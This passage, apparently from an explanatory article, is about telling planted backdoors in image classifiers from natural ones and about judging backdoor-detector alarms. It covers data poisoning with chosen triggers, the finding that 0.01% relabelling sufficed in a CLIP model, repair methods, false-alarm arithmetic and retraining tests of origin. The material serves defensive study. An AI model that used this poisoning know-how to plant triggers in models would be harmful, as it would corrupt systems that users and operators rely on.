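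However, the attackers need different kinds of access. The attacker in Tao and colleagues' study uses the trained model and a small number of sample pictures to find a natural backdoor. Someone who poisons the training data can choose the pattern in advance and may never need to see the finished model. They can also choose an object that suits them as the trigger, such as a particular pair of sunglasses, whereas someone searching for a natural backdoor has to use whatever pattern works.

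Liu and colleagues designed EX-RAY to tell injected backdoors from natural features, and one of their three reasons for doing so is fairness to the people who make models. A network that distinguishes two similar birds will nearly always have a pattern that makes it mistake one for the other, and they argue that its makers don't deserve blame for this. They compare backdoor scanners to virus scanners, which people would stop trusting if they kept flagging harmless files.

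Their second reason is that users should reject a model with a planted backdoor as malicious, but can use one with natural backdoors cautiously, building in some tolerance for errors. They suggest that publishers of pretrained models state how similar the classes are, so that users know which confusions to expect.

Third, planted backdoors were easier to remove than natural ones in their small retraining experiment. A natural backdoor may come from a real resemblance between two classes, which retraining can hardly remove, or from a bias in the dataset, which needs better data to fix.

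Tao and colleagues treat planted and natural backdoors as one problem, but their results add to the evidence that the two need different remedies. They tried three repair methods designed for planted backdoors, including Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean pictures and then briefly retrains the network. None did much against natural backdoors. Hardening does more, but mainly against the type of pattern it targets. After hardening against patches, patterns that imitate a change of photographic style still worked 73.3% of the time, down from 89.9%.

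A defender can therefore block a suspicious image without knowing where the pattern came from, but needs evidence of the pattern's origin before accusing a supplier, discarding a model or choosing a repair method.

### How much an alarm is worth

Even for the narrower question of whether an image contains an attack, a positive pasting test can be weak evidence when attacks are rare. If r is the share of images that carry an attack, D the share of attacks the test catches and F the share of clean images it wrongly flags, then

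probability of an attack, given an alarm = r·D ÷ (r·D + (1 − r)·F)

Chou and colleagues report that, on average, SentiNet catches 96.2% of attacks and flags 4.6% of clean images. They don't say how common attacks are in practice, so the prevalences in the table are assumptions. The other rows use SentiNet's results on the two backdoored networks.

| Detection rates used | If 1 image in 1,000 is attacked | If 1 in 200 | If 1 in 20 |
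|---|---|---|---|
| SentiNet's averages | 2% | 9% | 52% |
| Face recognition, trigger square | 28% | 67% | 95% |
| Road signs, flower trigger | 0.6% | 3% | 25% |

At the average rates, if one image in 1,000 is an attack, 100,000 images would produce about 96 correct alarms and 4,635 false ones. An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by about 21, but because those odds start at 1 to 999, they rise only to about 1 to 48.

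The face-recognition row looks much better because SentiNet flagged only one of 400 clean portraits, but one false alarm is too few to estimate a rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate runs from about 0.006% to 1.4%. At one attack per 1,000 images, the probability that an alarm is correct could therefore be anywhere from 7% to 94%. A defender who expects attacks to be rare needs thousands of clean images to estimate the false alarm rate.

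Repeating the test helps only if the errors are independent. If two independent tests with SentiNet's average rates both gave an alarm, the probability would rise from 2% to about 30%. Pasting the same tennis ball onto another hundred host images isn't an independent test, because the property that caused the first false alarm will cause the second.

These probabilities also cover attacks of any kind, including adversarial patches on clean models. If half of the attacks that SentiNet catches used planted triggers, the probability that an alarm indicates a backdoor would be about 1% at the lowest prevalence and 5% at the middle one. That share is another assumption, and pasting experiments cannot measure it.

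### Evidence of origin

Training records are the most direct evidence. Once the defender has found a suspicious region, they can search the training set for it and check the labels, sources and dates of the pictures that contain it. False labels on varied pictures would strongly suggest poisoning. If the labels are correct, as with the hats, the sources matter more. It would be suspicious if one account had uploaded all the pictures on the same day, whereas a copyright mark traced to a horse photographer has an innocent explanation.

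Reese and colleagues recommend careful data sourcing and checks on where models come from, but say that nobody can validate every sample in a modern training set. Records of the data don't help if the attacker edited the weights of a finished model, though comparing the model file with the version its maker released could reveal the tampering.

Retraining can provide further evidence. The defender uses the same procedure to train two new networks, one on the same data and one on that data without the pictures that contain the region, and then runs the pasting test on both. In each row below, the region transfers in the suspect model.

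| Retrained on the same data | Retrained without those pictures | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers | Does not transfer | The pictures caused it, by design or by accident |
| Does not transfer | Does not transfer | Someone edited the weights, or the pattern was fitted to one model |
| Transfers | Transfers | The region uses features common in the remaining data |

Training varies from run to run, so the defender should train several networks of each kind. The last row fits many of the natural backdoors that Tao and colleagues found, since patterns computed on three networks usually worked on others trained on the same dataset. It also fits an adversarial patch optimised on several networks at once.

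A defender might mistake the first row for proof of poisoning. When Khaddaj and colleagues deleted the suspicious pictures and retrained, every attack's success rate fell below 4%, which is good evidence that those pictures had caused the backdoor. But deleting every picture with a tennis ball would probably stop the tennis ball from working too. Retraining can identify which data are responsible, but it can't establish why they are in the dataset. Using a network trained on separate data that the defender trusts has a related limit. A region may fail to transfer in that network only because the two datasets differ in ways unrelated to poisoning.

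The defender can also check whether the region occurs in natural images. If a square of apparently random pixels doesn't appear in a large collection of trusted photographs, it is probably artificial. The collection has to be large because even a very rare trigger can work. In one of Huang and colleagues' CLIP models, relabelling 0.01% of the pictures was enough. To show with 95% confidence that a pattern occurs naturally in fewer than 0.01% of pictures, the defender would need to find no match in about 30,000 trusted ones.

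If a pattern is absent from ordinary photographs, that suggests it is artificial, but an adversarial patch is artificial too, so this check works best together with retraining. Finding the pattern in photographs is even less conclusive, because a trigger can be a common object. Hats made a good trigger because they are common in photographs.
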